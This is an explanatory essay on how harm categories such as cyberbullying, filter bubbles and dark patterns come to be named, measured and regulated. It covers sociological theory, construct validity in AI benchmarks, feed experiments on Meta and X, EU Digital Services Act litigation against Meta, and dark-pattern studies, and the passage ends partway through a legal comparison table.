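# How new harm categories for AI systems become accepted, measured and regulated

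## How a worry becomes a measured and regulated harm

A harm category is a named kind of damage or wrong that people attribute to a technology, such as cyberbullying. That word came into use around 2000, when parents and teachers wanted a name for the cruelty children faced in text messages and chat rooms. Researchers added it to school surveys, and in 2015 Australia's parliament wrote it into law. The Online Safety Act of 2021, which replaced the 2015 law, defines "cyber-bullying material" as online material that an ordinary reasonable person would take to be aimed at a particular Australian child and likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate that child. If a platform fails to act on a complaint, a public official, the eSafety Commissioner, can order it to remove the material, normally within 24 hours.

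Filter bubbles, dark patterns, problematic internet use, addictive design, algorithmic discrimination, psychological harm from chatbots and catastrophic AI risk are also harm categories, but their progress toward acceptance, measurement and regulation varies widely. For any of them to become a measured and regulated harm like cyberbullying, five things have to happen: someone names the harm, other people accept that it is real and that it matters, someone defines it precisely enough to determine what counts as a case, someone measures it, and a legislature, regulator or court bases a rule on it.

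The order of these steps varies. A legislature can define a harm before researchers agree on how to measure it, and a questionnaire can spread around the world while its users still argue about what it measures. By 2015, psychologists had been surveying schoolchildren about bullying for decades, yet the Australian definition of cyberbullying depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from reading the message, not on any questionnaire.

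### Naming and acceptance

Harris (2013), in *Studying the Construction of Social Problems*, points out that defining a public problem as a harm that hurts enough people badly enough settles little. Somebody still has to decide whether "enough" means 1,000 people or 100,000, and how much physical, emotional or economic harm counts.

In the 1971 article *Social Problems as Collective Behavior*, the American sociologist Herbert Blumer argued that a problem exists for a society only once the society recognises it. He divided the process into five stages. The first is emergence, when some people begin to treat a condition as a problem. The second is legitimation, when the press, the churches, officials or other respectable bodies agree that the matter deserves a hearing. Many worries fail to win this agreement and go no further. The third is mobilisation, when supporters and opponents fight over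 what the problem is and what to do about it. In the fourth stage, their bargaining produces an official plan, which commits the government to one of the competing definitions. The last is implementation, when the people who carry out the plan and the people it restricts change it in ways its drafters did not quite intend.

Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse went further in their book *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They argued that a social problem consists of the claims people make, through petitions, boycotts and publicity campaigns, that some condition is intolerable and that an institution should act. They called this activity claims-making. They called the conditions "putative" to avoid vouching for them. *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On* (Schneider, 2018) defends that restraint against readers who took it for a denial of reality. Spector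 and Kitsuse studied whether a claim was viable, meaning whether people kept making it and acted on it, and set aside whether it was true. In their view, studying how "organised crime" became a public problem is a separate job from studying organised crime.

When a regulator adopts a term such as "dark pattern", that is strong evidence that the claim was viable, but weak evidence that the harm is common or that the technology causes it. Anyone who wants to know those things has to investigate them directly.

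Spector and Kitsuse also offered a provisional sequence. As Miller (2018) summarises it in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, claims-makers first persuade others that their concern is justified, and then that their proposed response is reasonable. Once an institution has adopted the response, critics attack it as inappropriate. Finally, some of the critics organise to build alternative institutions. Unlike Blumer's sequence, which ends with a plan in operation, this one continues with new claims prompted by the plan.

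Miller has serious doubts about such stage models, and they seem justified. Researchers who use these models tend to study campaigns that ended in an institution and overlook worries that came to nothing, which makes success look normal. Any set of well-known harm categories has the same bias, since a category that nobody accepted is hard to find. Harris instead describes "contingent careers", in which the media may or may not publicise a claim, policymakers may or may not hold hearings, and at any point people can lose interest or decide that the matter was never so bad.

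Acceptance of a harm can also fade. Miller's example is *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s American film that linked marijuana to violent assault, insanity and suicide, and was closely aligned with a campaign at the time to criminalise the drug. By the 1970s, college audiences were watching it as a comedy.

### From a word to a number

People can accept a name without agreeing on what it covers. Two parents may both think bullying is a serious problem while one is thinking of beatings and the other of a daughter whom nobody invites to parties. Social scientists call bullying a construct, an abstract property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from visible signs.

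In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, set out a four-level scheme for keeping track of that inference. They adapted it from one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001.

The first level, the background concept, is everything people mean by a word. For bullying, that includes beatings, missing invitations and much else. The second level, the systematised concept, is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings. Psychologists of the 1970s, for instance, defined bullying as intentional, repeated aggression by more powerful children against less powerful ones. A finished definition also states which observable signs count and how they combine. The third level, the measurement instrument, is the concrete procedure. A well-known example is the psychologist Dan Olweus's questionnaire, in which pupils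 read a definition of bullying and report how often it has happened to them in the past couple of months. The fourth level is the measurements themselves, in this case the pupils' answers.

Operationalisation is the move from the second level to the third, and it involves many small decisions that affect the result. One is the cut-off, the score at which a person starts to count as a case. Researchers using the Olweus questionnaire commonly count a pupil as bullied from "2 or 3 times a month" upwards. If they counted "once or twice" as well, the reported number of victims would jump even though no child's experience had changed. Wallach and colleagues note that researchers often go back and revise the definition because of cost and feasibility.

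The scheme is meant to separate arguments about the definition, such as whether shunning should count as bullying, from arguments about the instrument, such as whether its questions detect shunning. Teachers, parents and legislators can take part in arguments about the definition without any statistics, provided that someone has written it down.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often appear to go straight from a broad background concept to a measuring instrument, without first defining the concept precisely. The instrument is usually a benchmark, a standard set of test items for comparing models. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both start from a high-level definition of a stereotype that does not explain what stereotyping looks like in a text. The crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, therefore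 have to use their own ideas of what counts. One worker may consider a factually true generalisation about a group a stereotype while another may not, and the benchmark score combines their answers.

A similar gap affects claims that a model "regurgitates" its training data, which matter in copyright and privacy disputes. Somebody has to decide whether the copied run must be at least 30 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) or 50, and whether a translation counts, and each choice changes what the resulting figure means.

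Wallach and colleagues give a contrasting example, text that demeans social groups. They pick the groups, list linguistic patterns that previous research has tied to demeaning speech, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and count how often those patterns occur. The list may well be wrong, but without it people couldn't object to specific omissions. People with disabilities, for example, might object that it leaves out being called "inspirational".

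Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, repeat the complaint about the missing level and try out a remedy. They brought an existing definition of "erasure" (roughly, speech that harms groups by denying their existence, differences or suffering) to 23 people in six workshops. Participants gave their own definitions and examples, and sorted sample sentences into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. Their understanding largely matched the researchers' definition, though they found blurred boundaries and missing cases. Twenty-three participants are too few to show that the definition suits the public at large, but the workshops do show that people outside the field can argue productively about a definition before anyone builds a test on it.

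### Whether the number means what it says

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it measures. Researchers assess it with several kinds of indirect evidence, because there is no true bullying score to compare the questionnaire against.

Researchers can start by checking whether a measure's content matches the definition of the harm. If the definition of bullying includes shunning but the questionnaire asks only about hitting and name-calling, the questionnaire is too narrow. If the definition requires repetition but the questionnaire counts a single quarrel between friends, it is too broad. Researchers can also check the definition against the background concept, but experts may disagree at this step because some background concepts are themselves contested.

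Next, scores should agree with other measures of the same thing, which is called convergent validity. Researchers could ask classmates to name the pupils who get picked on and compare those names with the questionnaire results. If the two disagree, either measure may be wrong, or the pupils and their classmates may be using different definitions.

Scores should also differ from scores on measures of different things. This test, called discriminant validity, is easier to forget. Bullied children are often unhappy, so some overlap between bullying and unhappiness scores is expected. But if the two correlate almost perfectly, the bullying questionnaire may only be measuring unhappiness. This risk is especially high for new harm categories, because they usually resemble older ones. A scale for a new technological disorder, for example, has to detect something that existing scales for anxiety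 or low mood do not.

A good bullying score should also help predict things outside the questionnaire that researchers already have reason to connect with bullying, such as absence from school. Wallach and colleagues list a closely related criterion, hypothesis validity, which is whether the scores match what researchers already know about the construct. They also list face validity, which is essentially whether the measure looks reasonable, but they consider it too subjective to rely on alone.

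Their last test, consequential validity, concerns what happens once people use the measure. If a ministry ranks schools by their bullying scores, for example, head teachers have a reason to discourage pupils from reporting, and the scores may fall while the bullying continues.

Researchers have to repeat these tests when they use a measure in a new setting, because a questionnaire that works for playgrounds may fail for group chats. There is no fixed threshold at which a measure becomes valid enough, though Wallach and colleagues hold that the standard should rise with the stakes.

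### When the definition moves

Definitions of harm also tend to widen over time. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, named this "concept creep" in *Concept Creep* (2016). Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of case, and vertical creep extends it to milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how the concept of bullying widened in both ways. It spread horizontally from children to adults at work, from intimidation to shunning, and from the playground to the internet. It spread vertically as people began to apply it to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or had a target at least as powerful as the perpetrator.

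Australia's statute partly fits the pattern. It covers online conduct and requires neither repetition nor an imbalance of power, so a single message from one classmate to another can qualify. But it does not lower the threshold for severity, because it qualifies every effect it lists with the word "seriously".

Sociologists had noticed such widening earlier and called it domain expansion. *Beyond Case Studies* (Best, 2015) suggests a reason unrelated to evidence. It is probably easier to stretch a category that people already accept than to rouse them about a new one. If everyone agrees that child abuse is bad, a campaigner can present something else that hurts children as a form of child abuse. Some advocates may deliberately start with a narrow definition that few will oppose and widen it later. Claims-makers can also shrink a category by arguing that some case never belonged in it.

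Widening a harm category can bring real gains, such as the recognition of neglect as a kind of abuse, as well as possible losses, such as the trivialising of severe cases (Haslam and colleagues describe both). It becomes a problem when the category extends beyond the evidence or no longer separates harmful cases from harmless ones, and "concept inflation" is a better term for this. Widening also makes surveys harder to compare over time, because a bullying survey from 1985 and one from 2025 may use different definitions.

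### Harm and risk of harm

A risk of harm lacks the victim and date that a past harm has, at least in principle. Safety science, the engineering discipline that deals with accidents, usually defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, according to Fearnley and Habli (2025) in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. It considers a system safe if the system poses no unacceptable risk. Eliminating all risk is rarely practical, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable, and that judgement varies between industries.

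Showing that a message humiliated a particular child requires an account from the child or witnesses, and some reason to think the message was the cause. Showing that it was likely to humiliate requires only the message and a view of how children generally react. The Australian definition uses the likelihood standard, so the Commissioner can act without proof that the child suffered.

Suppose a study finds that some feature of an app doubles the risk of a disorder. The amount of harm depends on the base rate, the share of people who would have the disorder anyway. Doubling a base rate of 1 in 10,000 adds one case for every 10,000 users, while doubling a rate of 1 in 10 adds a thousand. Even when the base rate is known, researchers cannot tell from the study which users would have stayed well without the feature. A court hearing one user's claim for damages has to decide whether that user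 would have.

The hardest risks to assess are those of events that have never happened. Their severity may be enormous, but there are no past cases from which to estimate their likelihood, and a regulator who waits for such cases can act only after harm has occurred.

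## Filter bubbles: rules without an agreed measure

A filter bubble is, roughly, the narrow range of information a person sees when software selects it to match what they have liked before. The American activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser popularised the term in 2011, and politicians and journalists took it up within a few years. Legislators in Europe and the United States drafted rules even though researchers still disagreed, as they do now, about what counts as a filter bubble.

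### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, trace the worry about filter bubbles back to at least the 1950s, decades before the web. They count the novelist Philip K. Dick's "homeostatic newspaper" and the communication researcher Joseph Klapper's description of mass communication as an "agent of reinforcement" among its forerunners. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, then head of the MIT Media Lab, looked forward to a "Daily Me", an electronic newspaper tailored to a single reader's interests.

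The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was less enthusiastic, and in 2001 he popularised the term "echo chamber" for groups of people who mostly hear from others like themselves. In his early account people do most of the sorting, whereas Pariser later blamed software.

Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* opens with an anecdote quoted in *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019). In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news. Pariser suspected that the search engine had tailored the results to each of them.

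The book puts several worries under the one name. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, pick out four:

- People receive "a kind of invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas".
- They have fewer of the chance encounters that lead to insight.
- Their confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe, grows stronger.
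- Stories about sex, power and gossip get through most easily, because people click on them first.

These worries call for different evidence. For example, gossip could fill every feed in a country even if everyone saw the same gossip. The BP story suggests another worry, the loss of a shared picture of events. Pariser describes both friends as educated and left-leaning, so their politics probably didn't explain the difference in their results.

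The term spread despite its vagueness. In his farewell speech in January 2017, President Obama warned that many people found it safer "to retreat into our own bubbles". Pariser had applied the term first to search results and then to Facebook's news feed, but Obama was talking about people who choose their own company. This is horizontal concept creep, from search engines to social media to life offline.

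### Three measurements under one label

Pariser never defined filter bubbles precisely, so researchers who studied them had to supply their own definitions. Albert and colleagues found 116 empirical studies published between 2011 and 2024 that met their criteria. They analysed these in batches of ten and stopped after 40, when further papers added nothing new to their framework. The 40 studies measured three different things.

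Some researchers measure filter bubbles by what the software shows users. One team, for instance, compared how varied the recommended articles on two news websites were in topic and politics. Other researchers look at what users consume, and identify a bubble when the range of items shrinks. Still others study whether repeated recommendations entrench what users want or believe. Some studies measure more than one of these.

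The measures can easily give different results for the same person. Anna, an invented user, leans left and gets her news from a social media app. In January the app shows her 100 links to political articles, 50 from left-leaning sites and 50 from right-leaning ones, and she opens ten from each side. In June the app again shows her 50 of each, but she opens 18 from the left and two from the right.

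Stray and colleagues list definitions and metrics from the literature, which can give different results for the same user. A 2022 definition of a filter bubble is "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". A hypothetical user, Anna, gets recommendations as mixed in June as they were in January, so she is not in a filter bubble by this definition. A 2020 metric is the share of a user's visits to news sites that went to sites with the opposite political slant. Anna's share has fallen from 50% to 10%, so she has entered a filter bubble if the cut-off is 25%. Neither calculation measures whether her opinions have changed.

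The choice of measure also affects how to respond to filter bubbles. If the problem is what the app shows, changing the ranking might help. But it might not help Anna, because her feed is already balanced and she scrolls past half of it.

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined a much larger set of studies, 129 in all, and found that results depend on the method. They treated echo chambers and filter bubbles as one subject. By their count, 76 studies supported the hypothesis that social media users end up among the like-minded, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave it little or no support.

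In 85 of the studies, researchers analysed data traces from the platforms, mostly as networks of who retweeted, followed or liked whom. They used a program to find densely connected clusters, and often found that the members of a cluster shared a political leaning. Another 20 studies were surveys, most of which asked people about all the media they used, including newspapers and television. The surveys tended to find much less isolation. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may retweet only fellow partisans and still watch the evening news.

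Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the findings overall support the hypothesis, but the split of 76 against 26 is weak evidence for Pariser's claim. Like-minded people gathered in clubs and pubs long before algorithms ranked feeds, so a cluster of them on Twitter does not show that an algorithm put them there. The sample is also skewed. Of the 129 studies, 54 concern the United States, where a two-party system may make opposing clusters easier to find, and most of the platform studies cover Twitter or Facebook, which used to give researchers easier access to data.

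### The case against the concept

Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, thinks it may be time to let the term "filter bubble" fall out of use. His case is strongest on search engines, where Pariser's argument began. Three studies from 2018, in the United States and Germany, found that people with different politics and interests got largely the same search results.

Bruns cites a 2016 survey in which only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. Other surveys found that people who come across news on social media by accident use more news sources than people who don't use social media at all. Even extremists seem to know what the other side thinks, since readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the *New York Times*. Bruns concludes that people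 see opposing views but reject them, so the filter that matters is in their heads.

Bruns also suggests that the idea of filter bubbles benefits party leaders who have lost voters and newspapers that have lost readers, because they can blame an algorithm instead of asking what they did wrong.

Part of the disagreement comes from Bruns's definition. He says a filter bubble forms when a group of people choose to communicate with each other "to the exclusion of outsiders". This leaves out the algorithm, which was central to Pariser's argument, and requires near-total isolation. Suppose Anna's app had cut right-leaning links from 50 in 100 to 20. She would be in a filter bubble by the 2022 definition but not by Bruns's, since she would still encounter the other side every day. Bruns makes a good case that sealed bubbles are rare, but this does not rule out milder narrowing. He also allows for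 exceptions at the political extremes, such as anti-vaccination groups and Facebook followers of Germany's far-right AfD.

Stray and colleagues agree that the term "filter bubble" is too muddled for research, but they don't think the worry is baseless. They suggest studying a feedback loop instead, in which what people engage with affects what the software shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. Researchers would have to measure all three consistently and test each causal link. Stray and colleagues believe each link probably exists in some form, often with small effects, but nobody had yet shown the complete loop on a real platform.

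They also give reasons to distrust reassuring averages. A feed might have almost no effect on most people and a large one on a few, or an effect that takes years to build up. Counts of site visits can also overstate how varied a person's reading is, because a conservative who visits the *New York Times* may read only the articles they agree with, or arrive through a post that mocks the article.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

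To test whether a feed changes what people think, researchers have to change it for some users and compare them with others. During the 2020 US election, academics did this with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

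Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the effect of filter bubbles more directly in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. They cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the treatment group's feeds. This had no measurable effect on polarisation in beliefs or attitudes either.

Both teams took something away from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of giving people the algorithm after a period without it. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one showing only accounts they followed ("Following"). The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

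At the start, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, each comparing people who had to switch feeds with people who kept the feed they had.

| Effect of switching, in percentage points | Algorithm on (1,206 people) | Algorithm off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
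| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Holds anti-Zelensky views | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. About three times as many people took part in the switch-off comparison, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference.

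Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists whose posts it showed them. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found there, so they still saw those accounts' posts. If this is right, the 2020 experiments showed only that removing Meta's algorithms for a few months did not undo whatever influence they may already have had.

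Differences between the two groups of users could also explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were, for example, slightly older and more often college-educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, such as a desire for control. The results come from one platform during one summer, and X can change its algorithm at any time.

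Even if the effect is real, a shift in opinion does not establish a filter bubble, since a newspaper that prints the same editorial for every reader can also shift opinion. A filter bubble gives people more of what they already agree with, so Democrats' feeds should have become more liberal and Republicans' more conservative. On X, the algorithmic feed was more conservative for both. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, against 5.4% in their chronological ones, so by this measure the algorithm gave Democrats a slightly more mixed feed. For Republicans and independents, the share was 54.2% against 52.4%. Switching between the two feeds, in either direction, did not significantly affect party loyalty or hostility between the two sides.

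Some of the data fit Pariser's account better. Among posts by political activists, the algorithm favoured each user's own side, so a researcher who counted only those posts might find a filter bubble where one who counted all political posts in the same feeds would not. The opinion shift also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to conservative messages, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

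### Laws that offer a way out of the feed

In 2019, American senators introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which takes its name from Pariser's book, according to the legal blog Password Protected (2019). The bill would have covered companies that collected data from more than a million users and earned more than $50 million a year. These companies would have had to tell users about any "opaque algorithm" and let them switch to a version of the service without one.

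Jackson Walker's *Proposed Bill Seeks to Limit the Audacity of Opacity on the Internet* explains that the later House version treated an algorithm as opaque if it ranked information using data about the particular user. The alternative could not use such data unless users had supplied it for that purpose. The definition did not depend on how narrow the results were, so an algorithm that used personal data to show people more opposing views would also have counted as opaque.

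Supporters of the bill gave different reasons for it. In EPIC's *Senators Propose Alternative to Opaque Algorithms*, Senator John Thune describes the bill as being about "transparency and consumer control", a reason that doesn't require filter bubbles to exist. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff's reason does, because she says that filter bubbles "divide and conquer".

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the House bill in November 2021. It died after referral to a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021). Legislators then added the proposal to the Kids Online Safety Act, as section 13 in 2023 and as Title II in 2024, but neither version became law.

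The European Union adopted rules of this kind in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria by which they rank content and any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred option at any time, directly and easily from the part of the service where the ranking takes place. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

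To enforce these articles, a regulator or claimant has to show that an explanation or option is missing or too hard to reach, whether or not the profiled feed narrows anyone's view of the world.

The Dutch digital-rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the feed without profiling and the apps went back to the profiled feed each time people reopened them. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found breaches of Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the judges did not accept that moving to another section of an app is a deliberate choice to return to profiling. They held that making people choose repeatedly tires them out and infringes their autonomy, which also conflicts with the ban on dark patterns in Article 25.

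The judges ordered Meta to remember users' choices and make the option easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance, up to €5 million. The evidence concerned buttons and menus, and Bits of Freedom did not have to prove that profiling had narrowed what anyone read. On appeal, the parties argued over whether Instagram users understand that a small "v" next to "For You" opens a menu, and the judges found it plausible enough that they do.

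Meta made the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, after the election, because the appeal court had suspended enforcement until the end of 2025. In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in these preliminary proceedings, but it said it would contest it in a full case on the merits.

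Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. The court had not ruled by the end of July 2026, when Fabbri wrote. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") described months of checking whether Meta was obeying the orders. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the DSA means, as the Dutch government pointed out in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

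If the purpose of the switch is to give people autonomy, it succeeds as soon as they can use it to turn the algorithm off. There is little evidence that it reduces political effects, since researchers turned the algorithm off on Facebook, Instagram and X and detected no change in attitudes.

Article 34 of the DSA, by contrast, does require platforms to examine effects. At least once a year, the very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Neither article mentions filter bubbles, and a platform can owe these duties because of disinformation alone. But a regulator who wanted a platform to act against filter bubbles in particular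 would need a way to tell how serious they are.

In *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) note that researchers have rarely produced indicators an auditor could use, and offer a questionnaire called Bubblemetrix. Its four scales cover awareness of algorithmic selection, perceived variety of sources, ideological sameness and confirmation bias, and repeated engagement. They dropped a fifth scale, for exposure to echo chambers, because the answers to its questions were not consistent enough.

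The questionnaire was tried on 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election in 2025. That is under 7% of the 6,625 people who opened the survey, so the respondents may be unusually interested in the subject. A larger problem for an audit is that the questionnaire records respondents' impressions of their feeds. One item asks whether opinions in the feed reinforce the respondent's existing beliefs. A respondent might well say yes even if half the articles in their feed come from the other side.

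## Dark patterns: from a designer's list to a legal blacklist

A dark pattern is, roughly, a design in a website or app that gets people to do something they did not intend, such as paying for insurance that a shop has slipped into their basket. Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, introduced the term in 2010 on a website he had set up to name these designs and shame the companies that used them. The site defined them as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to" and listed 12 types. In a bait and switch, a person sets out to do one thing and something else happens. In confirmshaming, the button for refusing an offer is worded to make people feel guilty, for example "No thanks, I hate saving money".

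Dark patterns are easier to shame publicly than filter bubbles, since anyone can take a screenshot of a pre-ticked box. A Reddit forum for hostile designs had over 1.5 million members by the time *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) reviewed the research. California's voters put the term "dark pattern" into a privacy law in 2020. In February 2026, EU ministers called for better protection against dark patterns in the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026), and that November the European Commission proposed a blacklist of ten.

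### Nineteen definitions

Researchers first extended Brignull's list. In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues collected examples that people had posted on Twitter and sorted them into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Another list covered video games and included "grinding", which makes players repeat tedious tasks. A list for physical spaces included the "milk factor", which forces people to pass through a particular place to get what they came for. Other researchers asked whether a home robot's cuteness could be a dark pattern.

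By 2024 the lists overlapped so much that Gray and three co-authors merged ten of them, from academics and regulators, into a single ontology, a structured vocabulary with standard definitions. It has 64 types of dark pattern on three levels. For example, "obstruction" is a general strategy. One form of it is the "roach motel", a service that is easy to enter and hard to leave, and one form of that is the "immortal account", which users cannot delete.

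An ontology gives researchers and regulators common names for the types, but it doesn't explain what makes them all dark patterns. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar looked for an answer in 19 definitions from research papers, official reports, a bill and a statute. They found four kinds of element, none of which appeared in every definition. Nine definitions left out what the interface is like, four left out how it affects users, eight left out the designer's role, and ten left out who benefits or suffers.

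Suppose a designer makes a "Decline" link pale grey to match the company's logo, and many customers overlook it. The link is not a dark pattern under a definition that requires an intention to influence users, but it may well be under one that requires only that the design subverts their preferences. Even definitions that share an element can give it different roles. For instance, deception is essential in Gray's 2018 definition, but it is one of several alternatives in a 2019 definition, along with coercion and steering.

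Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar conclude that dark patterns, like violations of privacy, are a family of related concerns with no single feature in common. They recommend that researchers state why they object to a design and then measure the harm they have named. Researchers who object because people lose money should measure the losses, while those concerned about autonomy should find out whether people understood the choice and got what they wanted. A confirmshaming button that everybody ignores is unpleasant but does no harm by either measure.

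Meanwhile, critics had begun to dismiss dark patterns as needless worry over the kind of hard selling that shops have always done. A set of loosely related concerns was enough for a website that shamed companies, but it is a weaker basis for counting dark patterns or fining the companies that use them.

### Counting dark patterns

The best-known count is *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), by Arunesh Mathur, Gunes Acar and colleagues. They wrote a program that visited about 11,000 English-language shopping sites, put products in the basket and went as far as the checkout without paying. It saved the text of about 53,000 product pages. The researchers used software to group similar pieces of text, then read through the groups to look for dark patterns.

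The researchers found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites they examined. Low-stock messages were the most common type, followed by countdown timers. The researchers then checked which messages were false. Some offers continued after their timers ran out, and some shops used code that randomly generated "recent purchases". They confirmed 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites.

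The study showed that about 13% of the instances were deceptive. Many of the others may have been true, and a customer may be glad to know that only three pairs of the shoes they want are left. The count also misses many dark patterns. The program recorded only text, so it could not detect a misleading colour or a tiny button, and it never bought anything, so it could not test how hard it was to cancel a subscription.

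Other counts give very different results. A study that the European Commission published in 2022 found at least one dark pattern on 97% of 75 popular websites and apps. In a check that the Commission announced in 2023, national authorities looked for three types on 399 online shops and found at least one on 148 (37%). The range from 11% to 97% reflects differences in method rather than a rise and fall in the use of dark patterns. The 2022 researchers examined a small set of very popular services by hand and looked for many more kinds of design, including privacy settings.

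None of these counts measures harm, because nobody observed how customers responded. A countdown timer that every visitor ignores counts as much as one that costs thousands of people money.

### Testing whether they work

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, then both at the University of Chicago, observed people's choices directly. In the first experiment in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), about 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy. The researchers then told them they had been signed up for an identity theft protection service that would be free at first and later cost a monthly fee. Participants did not find out until the end that the service was invented.

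The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The screen recommended accepting, and the only alternative was "Other options", which led to another screen and a request for a reason. A third group saw more aggressive ones, and those who kept refusing had to sit through several pages about the dangers of identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question.

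In the control group, 11.3% of people accepted the service, compared with 25.8% of those who saw the mild patterns and 41.9% of those who saw the aggressive ones. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the designs must have caused most or all of the difference. Assuming the designs deterred nobody who would otherwise have accepted, they caused more than half of the acceptances in the mild group and nearly three-quarters in the aggressive group. The experiment can't be used to identify which people accepted because of the design.

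The aggressive patterns made participants angry, while the mild ones caused no comparable backlash. Naming and shaming may therefore be less effective against mild patterns, since customers may not complain about a design that has more than doubled sales. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild patterns.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual designs. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best, and raising the price made little difference. Messages urging people to act now did not increase sales. This weakens the case for treating the 2019 count as a measure of harm, because its most common types were low-stock messages and countdown timers, which also urge people to hurry. But the experiment offered an identity-theft protection service, which can't run out, and such messages may work better when stock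 is limited.

The experiments are strong evidence that some dark patterns change decisions, but weaker evidence that they cause harm. Nobody paid for the service, and some people who gave in might have benefited from a real one. The experiments also did not test whether people would have kept paying for months.

### What the law requires

Suppose an online shop displays "Only three left" beside a pair of shoes when it has 400 pairs in the warehouse. The law that applies determines whether this is illegal and what an authority has to prove.

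| Rule | What it covers | What an authority has to show |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | Choices about personal data | The interface substantially impaired users' autonomy or choice |
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Most commerce | The practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice |
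| US ban on unfair practices | Most commerce | It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh |
| Proposed DFA, Article 10 | Any trader's online interface | The interface is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour |
| Proposed DFA blacklist | Practices on the list | The trader used a listed practice |

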